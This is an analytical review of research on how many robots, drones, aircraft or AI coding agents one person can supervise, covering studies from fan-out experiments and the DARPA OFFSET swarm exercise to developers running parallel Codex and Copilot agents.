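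A fourth study, with ground vehicles patrolling a border fence, suggests dividing the work by task. When one person drove a vehicle and another watched its camera, they missed 2 per cent of the hazards on the fence. People who did both jobs alone missed 5 per cent, and took nine seconds to spot a hazard instead of three. When the same people only watched cameras, they covered five vehicles and missed 3 per cent. Only three people tried the last two arrangements, and the saving in staff depends on who drives, because five vehicles would need six people if each still needed its own driver.

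### Shared robots and spare capacity

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested at Brigham Young University whether a second operator raises output or mainly makes the work easier. Sixteen people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs. Half of each group had six robots for finding bombs inside buildings. The other half had those six plus eight more that cleared mines outdoors. The table gives results after 20 minutes, with the pairs' totals calculated from the published averages per person.

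| Measure | One person | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found with six robots | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Mines found with 14 robots | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| Robots in use with six robots | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Doubling the staff raised the number of bombs found by 42 per cent and the number of mines by only 9 per cent. According to Whetten and colleagues, extra robots had little to do in the bomb search because there were only five buildings. Most of the mines lay near the entrances to the buildings, and once those mines were gone, the rest were harder to find and mattered less, an effect the researchers call task diffusion.

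In the sessions with 14 robots, each member of a pair answered 42 per cent more of a simulated commander's questions than people working alone, and reported less mental effort and time pressure. Pairs also found more mines when one partner took charge of the mine-clearing robots. The correlation was 0.89, but it comes from eight pairs and may be inflated. The researchers measured specialisation by the difference in how many robots each partner used, so a pair that hardly used its mine-clearing robots would score low on specialisation and also find few mines.

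Whetten and colleagues then used a computer simulation to study how operators could use their spare capacity. An operator with free time can return to a robot before its neglect time runs out, which keeps the robot working better. In the simulation, one operator achieved the most with half of their capacity free, running five robots instead of the ten that the fan-out equation allowed. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one with ten, even after losing 20 per cent of their performance to communication.

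The size of this benefit depends on the model's settings. A fully occupied operator could raise each robot to only a tenth of its maximum performance before moving to the next, so extra attention could improve performance a great deal. Robots already working near their best would gain far less.

Pairs of operators also have to decide whether to share the whole fleet or split it. Queueing theory predicts shorter waits if they share. In the textbook queue used earlier, with 20-second jobs and operators who are busy 70 per cent of the time, a vehicle waits 47 seconds on average if each operator has a separate fleet. If two operators serve one common queue, the average wait drops to 19 seconds, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

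People gained less from sharing than this predicts. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, gave each of 24 pairs a fleet of 24 search-and-rescue robots. Half of the pairs shared all the robots, and in the others each partner took 12. Sharing made no significant difference to how many victims the pairs found or missed, but it reduced workload, especially for the more heavily loaded partner. The sharing pairs talked for an average of 178 seconds per session, compared with 53 seconds for the others, and the sharing pairs that talked more made fewer errors. Partners who shared also had 24 camera pictures each to watch instead of 12, which may have used up some of the time that sharing saved.

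### Two conflicts at once

NASA writes "m:N" for operations in which a few people (m) supervise a larger number of aircraft (N). Much of the measured evidence still concerns one person supervising several aircraft. Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tested active-duty drone pilots with one, three and five large simulated aircraft in busy Californian airspace. The pilots sent each aircraft to a series of targets, circling each target for four or five minutes. In every 40-minute session, other traffic came into conflict with their aircraft six times. An alert sounded, and the display showed which headings and altitudes were safe.

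The pilot could see the full traffic picture for only one aircraft at a time. If an alert concerned another aircraft, the pilot had to switch to it before steering it away.

| Measure | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a single conflict, aircraft already selected | 12.7 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| Response to a single conflict, another aircraft | – | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
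| Response when two conflicts began together, aircraft already selected | – | 17.2 s | 17.0 s |
| Response when two conflicts began together, other aircraft | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |
| Conflicts in which aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time spent circling after a task was over | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Tasks completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Pilots handled single conflicts about as quickly with five aircraft as with one. When two conflicts began together, pilots usually dealt with the selected aircraft first and turned to the other after about half a minute. Some didn't notice the second conflict until its alert became more urgent. Half a minute was nearly always soon enough here. Of the three losses of separation, one came from a late response and two from the pilot returning to the planned route too early.

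Pilots did much worse at jobs that had no alert. With five aircraft, they left each one circling for more than three and a half minutes after its task was over, because they had to watch the timers themselves. They were also slower to put an aircraft back on its route after a conflict, since no sound signalled that the danger had passed. Monk and colleagues call this a drastic loss of efficiency, but tasks completed per aircraft fell only from 2.9 with one aircraft to 2.5 with five. An owner with aircraft to spare might accept that loss. The pilots said they could comfortably manage about three aircraft at most.

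AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a more recent simulation with the air-taxi company Wisk. One person supervised three autonomous aircraft and spoke to air traffic controllers, both during routine flights and when something went wrong. The researchers measured response times, delays, awareness and workload, but AVweb doesn't report the results, so the exercise doesn't yet show that one person can safely supervise three air taxis.

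The evidence for a limit of four is also weaker than it may sound. Aerospace America reports that researchers from NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology showed operators still pictures of a display with ten aircraft. The operators worried about the amount of information, and the researchers concluded that going from four to ten would "fundamentally change the task". One consultant called this the first practical indication of the right ratio. But the operators had commented only on pictures, and in the team's real flights with five drones, each person monitored only one. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the number of aircraft per operator depends on what the operator has to do.

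### Handing an aircraft to a colleague

A single operator with two emergencies has to let one wait, but an operator in a team can pass an aircraft to someone else. Wolter and Davikoff, in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, asked 13 pilots, air traffic controllers and dispatchers how this should work. Over eight days, the group talked through 25 situations involving large cargo aircraft, including bad weather, missed approaches and a lost radio link to an aircraft. They arrived at these rules:

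- **Which aircraft to hand over.** The pilot normally keeps the aircraft in trouble and passes on the healthy ones, because a colleague can understand a normal flight much faster. The exception is a healthy aircraft approaching a busy airport. It may be safer to keep that one and hand over a faulty aircraft that is cruising in quiet airspace.
- **Who receives it.** The colleague should have time to spare and already know the local weather and traffic. Software could suggest candidates by tracking everyone's workload, and the candidate should be able to look at the flight before accepting it.
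- **Where to do it.** Planned handovers should take place when little is happening, for example near the edge of a controller's sector and before the first radio call to the next controller.
- **What to pass on.** Software should fill in a checklist with the aircraft's position, altitude, speed, clearances, faults and nearby traffic. The new pilot then verifies it.

The group disliked the idea of keeping spare pilots on standby because it would reduce the staff savings. But an overloaded pilot can only hand over an aircraft if another pilot has time to take it. If three pilots are each busy 90 per cent of the time and a storm hits all their aircraft, handing flights to one another won't help. The group also could not agree on when legal responsibility transfers.

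These rules are expert opinion, and Wolter and Davikoff did not time any handovers or count errors. In another series of NASA tests, staff did practise dealing with a closed landing site. One person closed the site, a second rerouted aircraft already in flight, and the operators then slowed or diverted their aircraft or broke off the landing. This divides the work by task, as in Porat and colleagues' study of ground vehicles, but it requires three people to act in the right order for one closure.

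Handing over healthy aircraft also assumes that the pilot still knows what the aircraft are doing. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, describe an experiment on whether people retain this knowledge after an interruption. Participants watch recordings of two or four air taxis and must occasionally stop to do a memory task. The researchers then freeze the recording to test each participant's situation awareness. By October 2024, they had tested eight of a planned 30 people and had no findings to report.

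### Seventy-six delivery drones

The largest fleets belong to delivery companies, whose pilots have very little to do for each aircraft. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six pilots from the drone delivery company Wing in the company's own simulator. Each pilot had about 30 drones in the air in one hour-long session and an average of 76 in the other, with a peak of 96. The software assigned the orders and flew the deliveries. The pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and could pause new departures.

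The researchers estimated workload from sensors worn by the pilots. It did not differ significantly between the two sessions and mostly stayed in the normal range. The pilots clicked less often with the larger fleet. They answered more than 92 per cent of questions about their awareness correctly. Adams and colleagues say the results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft make pilots perform worse.

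That conclusion goes too far. All six pilots had the larger fleet in their second session, when they knew the task better, and six people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The awareness questions were also easy. Two of the three asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or operation soon, and the answer was nearly always no. Naming any crewed aircraft on the screen was often enough for the third. Under the published scoring rules, a pilot who always answered no and named an aircraft at random would get at least 14 of the 18 questions (78 per cent) right.

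Most of the wrong answers came in the last ten minutes, when the weather turned bad and pilots had to pause departures. Some took a while to notice the change, which appeared only as a new line of weather code in a corner of the screen. This happened with both small and large fleets, which supports the view that the number of drones matters less than the display. The experiment left out the command that makes a drone land at once, and no drone needed individual help. It shows that one person can monitor flying conditions for 76 drones, but not that one person can handle several failing drones.

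Pilots in the Monk study had to steer each aircraft and talk to controllers about it, which helps explain why they found three aircraft enough. According to DRONELIFE, research from a July 2025 meeting of the NASA-sponsored m:N Working Group found that communication affects workload and performance more than the number of drones does.

### What the rules allow

In the United States, a person needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly more than one small drone at a time. A proposed rule, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight and make it easier for one person to oversee several aircraft. In early December 2026 it was still under federal review, with a deadline of 7 December.

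Other countries moved earlier. Chancey and Politowicz name Zipline in Ghana and Wing in Australia as the first delivery services in which one person supervises several drones, and cite a ratio of one to 24 for Zipline. That ratio is a ceiling for one company's aircraft, routes and staff. It doesn't measure how often 24 drones are in the air at once, or how quickly the operator responds when two of them need help. The researchers set the limit in Wing's simulator to 200 drones per pilot simply to get more of them into the air, so the setting doesn't mean that Wing is permitted to fly at that ratio.

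In Ukraine, one operator can send out several cargo drones together, but takes manual control of each for the final minutes. The number of drones one operator can handle then depends on when they arrive. Suppose each flies alone for 40 minutes and then needs five minutes of manual control. The fan-out equation gives nine drones, provided they arrive exactly five minutes apart. If two arrive together, one has to circle for five minutes, possibly within range of enemy fire, until the operator is free.

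## Swarms: a field exercise with 100 robots and a study of vanishing drones

An operator who must fly each cargo drone by hand at the end of its trip can't supervise many of them. In a swarm, the operator commands a large number of vehicles as a group, choosing a tactic and a place while software picks the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of controlling robots by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If robots work separately and each needs its own orders, twice as many robots take twice the effort. If they must act together but still need separate orders, effort grows faster. For example, an operator using two robots to push a box has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. If one order reaches the whole group, effort may hardly grow.

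Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds to give an order that sends five aircraft to search a building. The operator can send 100 aircraft to 20 buildings in under seven minutes, whereas ordering them one at a time would take 33 minutes. Suppose each aircraft also needs individual help for 30 seconds once an hour. With 100 aircraft, that adds 50 minutes of work an hour, however quick the orders are. The number of aircraft therefore matters little only if they solve nearly all their own problems.

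Some interfaces don't refer to individual vehicles. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes one in which the user draws on a touchscreen to show where the swarm should concentrate, and the rovers spread themselves out to match.

### The exercise at Fort Campbell

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested group command with real vehicles in a programme called OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). For the final exercise, in November 2021, two teams brought their swarms to a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The town had about 45 buildings in an area 300 metres across. Printed square codes represented clues, hostile fighters, bombs and medics. Some codes had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a vehicle that came too close. The swarm had to gather clues, use them to find an important target, and secure it.

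One team, CCAST, used small aircraft and ground robots costing $750 to $3,900 each. Its swarm commander worked in an upstairs room with no view of the vehicles, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. A typical order to search a building worked like this:

1. The commander points at the building and chooses the "Surveil" tactic.
2. Software picks the nearest free aircraft with suitable cameras, four for the walls and one for the roof.
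3. Each aircraft climbs to a random height between 25 and 50 metres, plans its own path and flies to the building.
4. It descends, sometimes to within five metres of the ground, and reads any codes it finds.
5. It returns to its launch spot when it has finished or its battery is low.

The commander could also choose the vehicles, but this took longer. Before each shift, the team prepared a mission plan containing many such tactics, and the commander released them in stages by pressing virtual buttons. The tactics resemble the plays in Playbook, whose developers also worked on this interface.

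### Overload that was both rare and frequent

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of CCAST's two commanders over 12 shifts. The team held eight shifts at the site and, because of rain, four in a hotel conference room with simulated vehicles only.

A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Software used these readings to estimate the mental, physical, speech and hearing parts of the workload. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so the researchers used an average for visual workload from an existing model of one person supervising one aircraft. They combined the parts into a score out of 100 every five seconds and classed 60 or more as overload.

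| Period | Estimates | Overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, noon to 2 p.m. | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |

The published share for all shifts is 3.2 per cent, apparently because the researchers divided 377 by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. They also write in their abstract that workload crossed the overload threshold frequently. This can be true even with such a small share, because overload came in short bursts. At five seconds each, 377 estimates add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours, spread over eight of the 12 shifts. The longest unbroken stretch lasted four and a quarter minutes. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says the commanders crossed the threshold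 "for a few minutes at a time".

The estimates are rough and could be too low or too high. Commanding a swarm through a headset is mostly visual work, but the calculation treated visual workload as a constant, so it could never push the total into overload. Stress probably pushed the total too high. During the longest overload on 16 November, physical workload was the highest of the four measured parts, although the commander was only standing in a room and moving two hand controllers. Adams and her co-authors attribute such readings to the effect of stress and fatigue on heart rate and breathing. The noise meter also kept failing, and random values based on its good readings replaced the bad ones.

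The commanders rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and these ratings were generally lower than the estimates. But ratings that far apart can easily miss a two-minute burst. On 17 November, only one rating was due during a peak, and a distraction prevented the researchers from collecting it.

### What overloaded the commanders

On 16 November, the team was performing for visitors and wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. The commander released eight large tactics in the first minute, and many of the aircraft blocked one another above the launch area. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, counted 241 blockages of up to a minute in the first hour, 195 of them shorter than 30 seconds. A blocked vehicle tries to find another path by itself, and commanders normally let it. With visitors watching, this commander stepped in early, stopping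 some tactics and using a "Nudge" command that makes an aircraft climb out of the way.

Part of this problem was a lack of space. Because GPS positions could be off by up to five metres, the vehicles had to stand five metres apart, and Brown and Adams found that the launch area could not hold 240 of them at that spacing. In their simulations, launching the aircraft in two waves reduced congestion, which would give a commander fewer blockages to deal with at once.

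The highest workload estimate of the day came seven minutes into the shift, when the commander was trying to work out which aircraft were still blocked and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been neutralised. The day's longest overload, more than three and a half minutes, came while the commander was trying to count how many vehicles were active, neutralised or in need of a new battery. Group commands let the commander send vehicles out quickly, but finding out what had happened to them still took a lot of work. A display that sorted the fleet into those three categories might have helped more than a faster way to give orders.

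The longest overload of the exercise came on 17 November, when the radio network was failing and the commander was struggling to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles. Half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out tasks, and the estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. This is the study's best evidence that surprises matter more than the number of vehicles. The evidence is weaker for real swarms, because simulated vehicles can't block one another.

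Both commanders said that choosing vehicles individually added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when the automatic choice was unsafe to use. The software treated real and simulated aircraft alike, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand to avoid launching a real one near the ground crew. Both also said that talking to colleagues while wearing the headset took effort.

### When vehicles dropped out

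A neutralised vehicle abandoned its task but could still move. Ground robots drove to a medic's code if the swarm had found one, and otherwise returned to the launch area. Aircraft flew back and landed. Once enough vehicles were down, a team member walked among them with a transmitter that revived them, and other team members changed the batteries. The commander then sent the vehicles out again.

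The commander therefore had to replace lost vehicles but never had to diagnose or rescue them. A neutralised vehicle reported its own condition and could still get home, unlike an aircraft with a failing engine or a wrong position on its map. The exercise is weak evidence about how a swarm commander would cope with such faults.

A real failure occurred on 17 November, when aircraft of one older model began falling soon after launch in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour. Colleagues urged the commander to recall the rest, but the interface wasn't receiving the vehicles' positions, and the commander couldn't send the order until the data came back. Estimated workload rose during those minutes. A commander may be able to recall a whole group with one order, but can lose contact with the whole group because of a single fault in the network or interface.

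### Whether one person can supervise 100 robots

Adams and her colleagues answer this question with "Yes!" at the start of their paper, but the answer depends partly on how they count the robots. On 16 November, the team set out 91 real vehicles, and 74 of them left the launch area in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team later added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though fewer were active at any one moment. According to Brown and Adams, most of the aircraft sent out at the start had returned within 15 minutes. The team deployed 110 different vehicles on 18 November, but both commanders shared the work. The clearest case of one commander with more than 100 vehicles active at once is the simulated swarm of 17 November.

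The number of vehicles per person also depends on who is counted. CCAST's commander was the only person giving orders to the swarm, but colleagues watched for safety, changed batteries and sometimes said which building to search next. The other team, from Northrop Grumman, had one operator control 174 vehicles. That operator worked with a commander who set the plan, an engineer who monitored the network and the vehicles' health, a field officer, and eight or nine support staff. Counting everyone, there were about 14 vehicles per person. Taranta and colleagues say they divided the jobs by how much one person could handle without being overloaded.

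CCAST's two commanders had helped develop the system. They had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so their results can't show how an ordinary soldier or firefighter would do after a short course. The study also had no comparison condition. The number of vehicles varied between shifts, but so did the weather, the mission and the state of the network, and nobody ran the same mission with 30 vehicles to see whether the commander would have missed less.

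Adams and colleagues judged success by whether the mission was completed and give no score for clues found or targets secured, so "successfully" is hard to check. On 16 November, the aim was to launch every working vehicle immediately, but 17 of the 91 had still not left after 35 minutes. On 17 November, network trouble took up most of the first hour and a half of a two-hour shift. The exercise does show that a highly trained person can keep dozens of real robots busy in a crowded town, with only brief periods of estimated overload. Whether a swarm of 100 would achieve more than one of 50 with the same commander remains untested.

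### When the swarm changes size

The number of aircraft in flight at Fort Campbell fell sharply as they returned, then jumped when the commander sent them out again. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes affect a person watching the swarm, separately from the effect of its size.

Thirty-four people recruited online, 16 for one study and 18 for another, watched seven-second clips from a simulator called HARIS (Human And Robot Interactive Swarm). In each clip, a flock of red, blue, green and yellow drones crossed a map, and one drone vanished between two and four seconds in. The viewer then reported its colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, the flock had 4 to 20 drones, and its size either stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, it had 8 to 24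 drones, and its size changed by up to 16.

The researchers compared each result with clips of the same size that followed a clip of equal size.

| Change from the previous clip | Workload rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4 more drones | Same or lower | No clear pattern |
| 2 or 4 fewer drones | Mostly same or higher | No clear pattern |
| 8 or 12 more drones | Little difference | Lower |
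| 8 or 12 fewer drones | Little difference | Higher |

Twelve drones therefore tended to feel easier after a clip with ten than after a clip with 14. Hunt and colleagues conclude that small increases let people adjust gradually, while some of the earlier strain remains after a small decrease. They think a large change startles people into starting afresh. Alternatively, people may partly repeat their last rating unless the flock looks obviously different. That would produce the same pattern without any lasting strain, and would fit the lack of a clear effect on accuracy.

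The third prediction, that larger changes would move workload further from the baseline, also did worse than the researchers suggest. The differences in workload shrank as the changes grew, yet the researchers count this as support. They give no significance tests for any of the patterns, and with so few participants, some of the differences could be due to chance.

The participants watched the drones but gave no orders, rescued none and had no other tasks. A real system could also report a missing drone automatically, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers suggest that designers add vehicles gradually and use large changes to relieve leftover strain. Adding vehicles gradually is sensible, especially since launching in waves also reduces congestion. Using large changes is riskier, because people were less accurate after a large increase. If the effect carries over to real swarms,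 sending out dozens of revived aircraft at once would make the commander more likely to miss something just as new blockages begin.

### FleetScape: a miniature city with up to 15 drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is a system for inspecting buildings. It has a model on a table too, but its operator can also take over any single drone. A mixed-reality headset places a miniature city in the operator's room, showing the drones, their routes and the surfaces they have already photographed. The drones fly themselves and choose which surfaces to photograph. The operator can zoom in on one drone, fly it by hand through its camera, or redirect it by placing route points in the model, while the others continue.

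Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in varying order. In each seven-minute session, they tried to photograph as many of 532 points on five buildings as they could. They also had to relaunch drones after charging and rescue any that lost GPS. The researchers froze each session three times to test the pilots' situation awareness. The last row of the table is calculated from the average per drone.

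| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points photographed per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points photographed in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Xu and colleagues put the limit at around ten drones. The fall in output per drone is poor evidence for this, because the task had only 532 points. That allows at most about 35 per drone in a fleet of 15, so a fleet that size could not have matched the 39.6 of the smallest fleet. Olsen and Wood saw the same task saturation in their mazes. Operators' awareness of the drones' condition suggests a lower limit, since it had already dropped by a quarter with ten drones and hardly changed after that.

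Awareness of mission progress held up better, but one of the questions used to measure it became easier with a larger fleet. Pilots had to name the buildings where drones were working, and with 15 drones and five buildings, "all of them" would often be nearly right. Scores on that question rose from 0.65 to 0.80. On a harder question, how many buildings had finished surfaces, they fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

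The researchers had chosen the fleet sizes using the fan-out equation for individually commanded vehicles. In trial sessions, a drone needed the pilot's attention about once every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. They treat this as an upper limit for reliable drones. Supervising that many would keep the pilot busy all the time, and the 70 per cent rule would reduce the number to seven. Most of the professional pilots thought five was realistic for actual flights.

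The study had only six pilots and tested no other interface for comparison, so it can't show whether the miniature city raised the limit. Pilots planned routes and took manual control more often with five drones than with 15, when they mostly left the drones on autopilot and dealt with alerts. One pilot described repeatedly running through a mental checklist of batteries, collisions and unfinished surfaces.

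The GPS failures explain much of this change. The researchers expected 0.4 failures per drone in each session, which is two with five drones and six with 15. A manual rescue took about 38 seconds, so six rescues would take nearly four of the session's seven minutes. Two pilots asked for a way to group the drones by building and command each group together, as OFFSET's commanders could. That would save time on routes, but each drone that lost GPS would still need its own rescue.

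## Supervising several AI agents at once

Software developers now supervise several AI coding agents at once, much as one operator supervises several uninhabited aircraft. Each agent takes a task in ordinary language, then reads files, runs commands and changes code by itself. A developer might set one agent to fix a bug, another to build a feature and a third to write tests, and then have to keep up with all three.

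Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed usage records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. More than 10 per cent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1 per cent of daily users inside the company regularly generated over 60 hours of agent work a day, which requires an average of at least two and a half agents running day and night. The records don't measure how closely anyone supervised the agents. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users find it mentally exhausting to supervise several agents at once.

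### Sheridan's five jobs become seven

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects. The developers then drew diagrams of how they had supervised the work. From these, the researchers turned Sheridan's five jobs (planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning) into seven stages:

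- **Plan:** the developer writes down the goal, the limits and the criteria for success. The agent can act on this text directly, so there is no separate step of teaching it the plan.
- **Monitor:** the developer reads the agent's reasoning and commands as it works.
- **Wait:** the developer leaves the agent running and does something else.
- **Review:** the developer inspects the finished code, runs tests and tries out the result.
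- **Teach:** the developer tells the agent what to correct.
- **Manual fix:** the developer corrects the code by hand.
- **Update assets:** the developer records lessons in files that agents will read in later tasks.

Sheridan treated review as part of monitoring and did not include a stage for waiting. Review and waiting both matter when a developer supervises several agents, because the developer can deal with another agent while waiting and has to review every finished run. One participant planned the next task while waiting, and another sometimes watched YouTube.

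Park and colleagues then applied the stages to 102 discussions on Reddit. In the first 30, they marked 1,114 relevant passages, of which 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. These counts reflect what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The study is also a weak test of whether the seven stages are the right ones, because the participants had seen Sheridan's scheme before they drew their diagrams, and a language model had selected the discussions by looking for those stages.

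Earlier interviews also suggest that developers review agents' work far more than they monitor it in progress. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits beforehand, worked out a plan with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent work. Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code, and they had to repeat it after every correction in case the agent had changed something else. To save time, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so they may need fewer corrections now.

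Developers also have to decide what an agent may do while it writes the code. Many agents stop and ask for permission before running a command, which is management by consent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, which made their consent a formality in those cases. In MIIIRO, by contrast, operators answered so quickly that management by exception became management by consent.

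The 61 per cent figure includes developers who were careless about only one type of request. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. Perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and get more requests, but the survey can't establish the reason. Most respondents said agents had reduced their workload, though many still found supervision mentally demanding.

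### ParallelPilot

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, directly studied people who work with several agents. They first interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. The developers had started running parallel sessions to use the time they spent waiting for a single agent. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, so they would return to a session and find that it had been stuck for some time.

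The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which works alongside existing coding agents. Its planner flags tasks that depend on each other or would change the same file. A log records what each agent has done. Each agent has a card on a dashboard, which turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer.

Sixteen other developers tested ParallelPilot on two small projects, each with six tasks and a 20-minute limit. They used it with GitHub's Copilot agent for one project and used Copilot alone for the other.

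| Average result | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking the agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing that an agent had finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

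All the differences are statistically significant except the last two. Developers completed tasks 63 per cent faster with the tool, but this doesn't isolate the benefit of having more agents, because they chose how many to use and the tool also planned their work and alerted them when to step in. Before using it, they watched a five-minute video about organising parallel work, which may have helped too. The difference might have been larger with more tasks, since 14 of the 16 developers finished all six with ParallelPilot.

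A bigger limitation is that the developers didn't have to review or merge any code. The researchers checked only that each completed task matched a real change. The 63 per cent gain therefore measures code produced, some of which might have failed a proper review.

The dashboard made it much easier to notice that an agent needed help, but no easier to correct it. Some participants said that checking each session by hand had kept them familiar with its work, but they lost that familiarity when the tool did the checking. RESCU's operators had a similar problem when software chose the next robot for them.

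### Fan-out without a measurement

No published experiment seems to have assigned people different numbers of AI agents to find out where performance levels off, so nobody has measured fan-out for AI agents as Olsen and Wood did for robots. In ParallelPilot's short test, which did not include code review, people chose to run an average peak of 3.25 agents, but they might have managed more or done better with fewer.

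*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compares 2,124 runs in which coding agents either divided a task among parallel helpers or did it in sequence. Working in parallel used more computing, and its effect on success varied with the tool and the task. The study compared ways to organise the agents and did not vary how many a person had to supervise. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for observing and steering groups of agents, but leaves experiments in which people steer several agents live to future research.

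A direct test would give each developer one, two, four or eight agents and plenty of independent tasks. It would count only the work that passed an independent review.

### From aircraft to agents

Without such a test, any fan-out figure for agents is inferred from research on aircraft and robots. The main terms translate as follows.

| Aircraft term | Counterpart for an AI agent | Evidence or inference |
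|---|---|---|
| Activity time | An unattended run, for as long as it makes useful progress | Developers do leave agents to run; treating a run as activity time is an inference |
| Interaction time | Briefing the agent, answering its questions and reviewing its work | Researchers have observed these activities; adding them into one time is an inference |
| Wait time | An agent stops for an answer, or keeps working on a mistake | Developers report unanswered questions; counting mistaken work as waiting is an inference |
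| Level of automation | What the agent may do without approval | Developers report giving their agents different amounts of autonomy |

Activity time is easy to overestimate. If an agent misunderstands its instructions after five minutes and works for another 15, the log records a 20-minute run. Only the first five minutes are activity time, and the rest is wait time because the agent needed help and didn't get it.

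In a hypothetical example, each agent works usefully for 20 minutes, and the developer then spends five minutes reviewing the result and giving it a new task. The activity-time equation gives 20 / 5 = 4, so four agents run at any moment while a fifth is idle during its review. The developer would have no time for anything else. Under the 70 per cent rule, the total would drop from five agents to three.

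The table changes the length of the run and the review.

| Constructed example | Agent's working time | Developer's time | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 20 min | 5 min | 4 |
| Longer task, review grows in proportion | 60 min | 15 min | 4 |
| Longer task, review grows more slowly | 60 min | 10 min | 6 |
| Longer task, review grows faster | 60 min | 25 min | 2.4 |
| Original task, then a 5-minute correction and a full second review | 25 min | 10 min | 2.5 |

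Longer runs therefore let a developer supervise more agents only if review time grows more slowly than running time. That seems likely when an agent searches for an hour and then changes three lines, but less likely when it spends the hour rewriting a dozen connected files. The ParallelPilot test left out code review, and Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews didn't time it, so neither can settle this. The interviewed developers divided their work into small tasks to make the results easier to check. This shortens each review but also each run, so it may not raise fan-out.

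In the original example, the developer can review 12 results an hour. A sixth agent would only add to the queue, unless the developer reviewed less carefully. Cutting each review from five minutes to two would raise the calculated limit from four agents to ten, whether the developer had found a better way to check the code or had stopped reading most of it. Fan-out is therefore a misleading measure for agents unless someone also checks the quality of the work.

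### Questions in a queue

The comparison with aircraft works best for queues. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that need the same person at once. One needs to know which time zone to use for daily sales figures. The other, working on an online checkout, asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each might find the answer in existing files, or could continue with parts of its task that don't depend on the answer.

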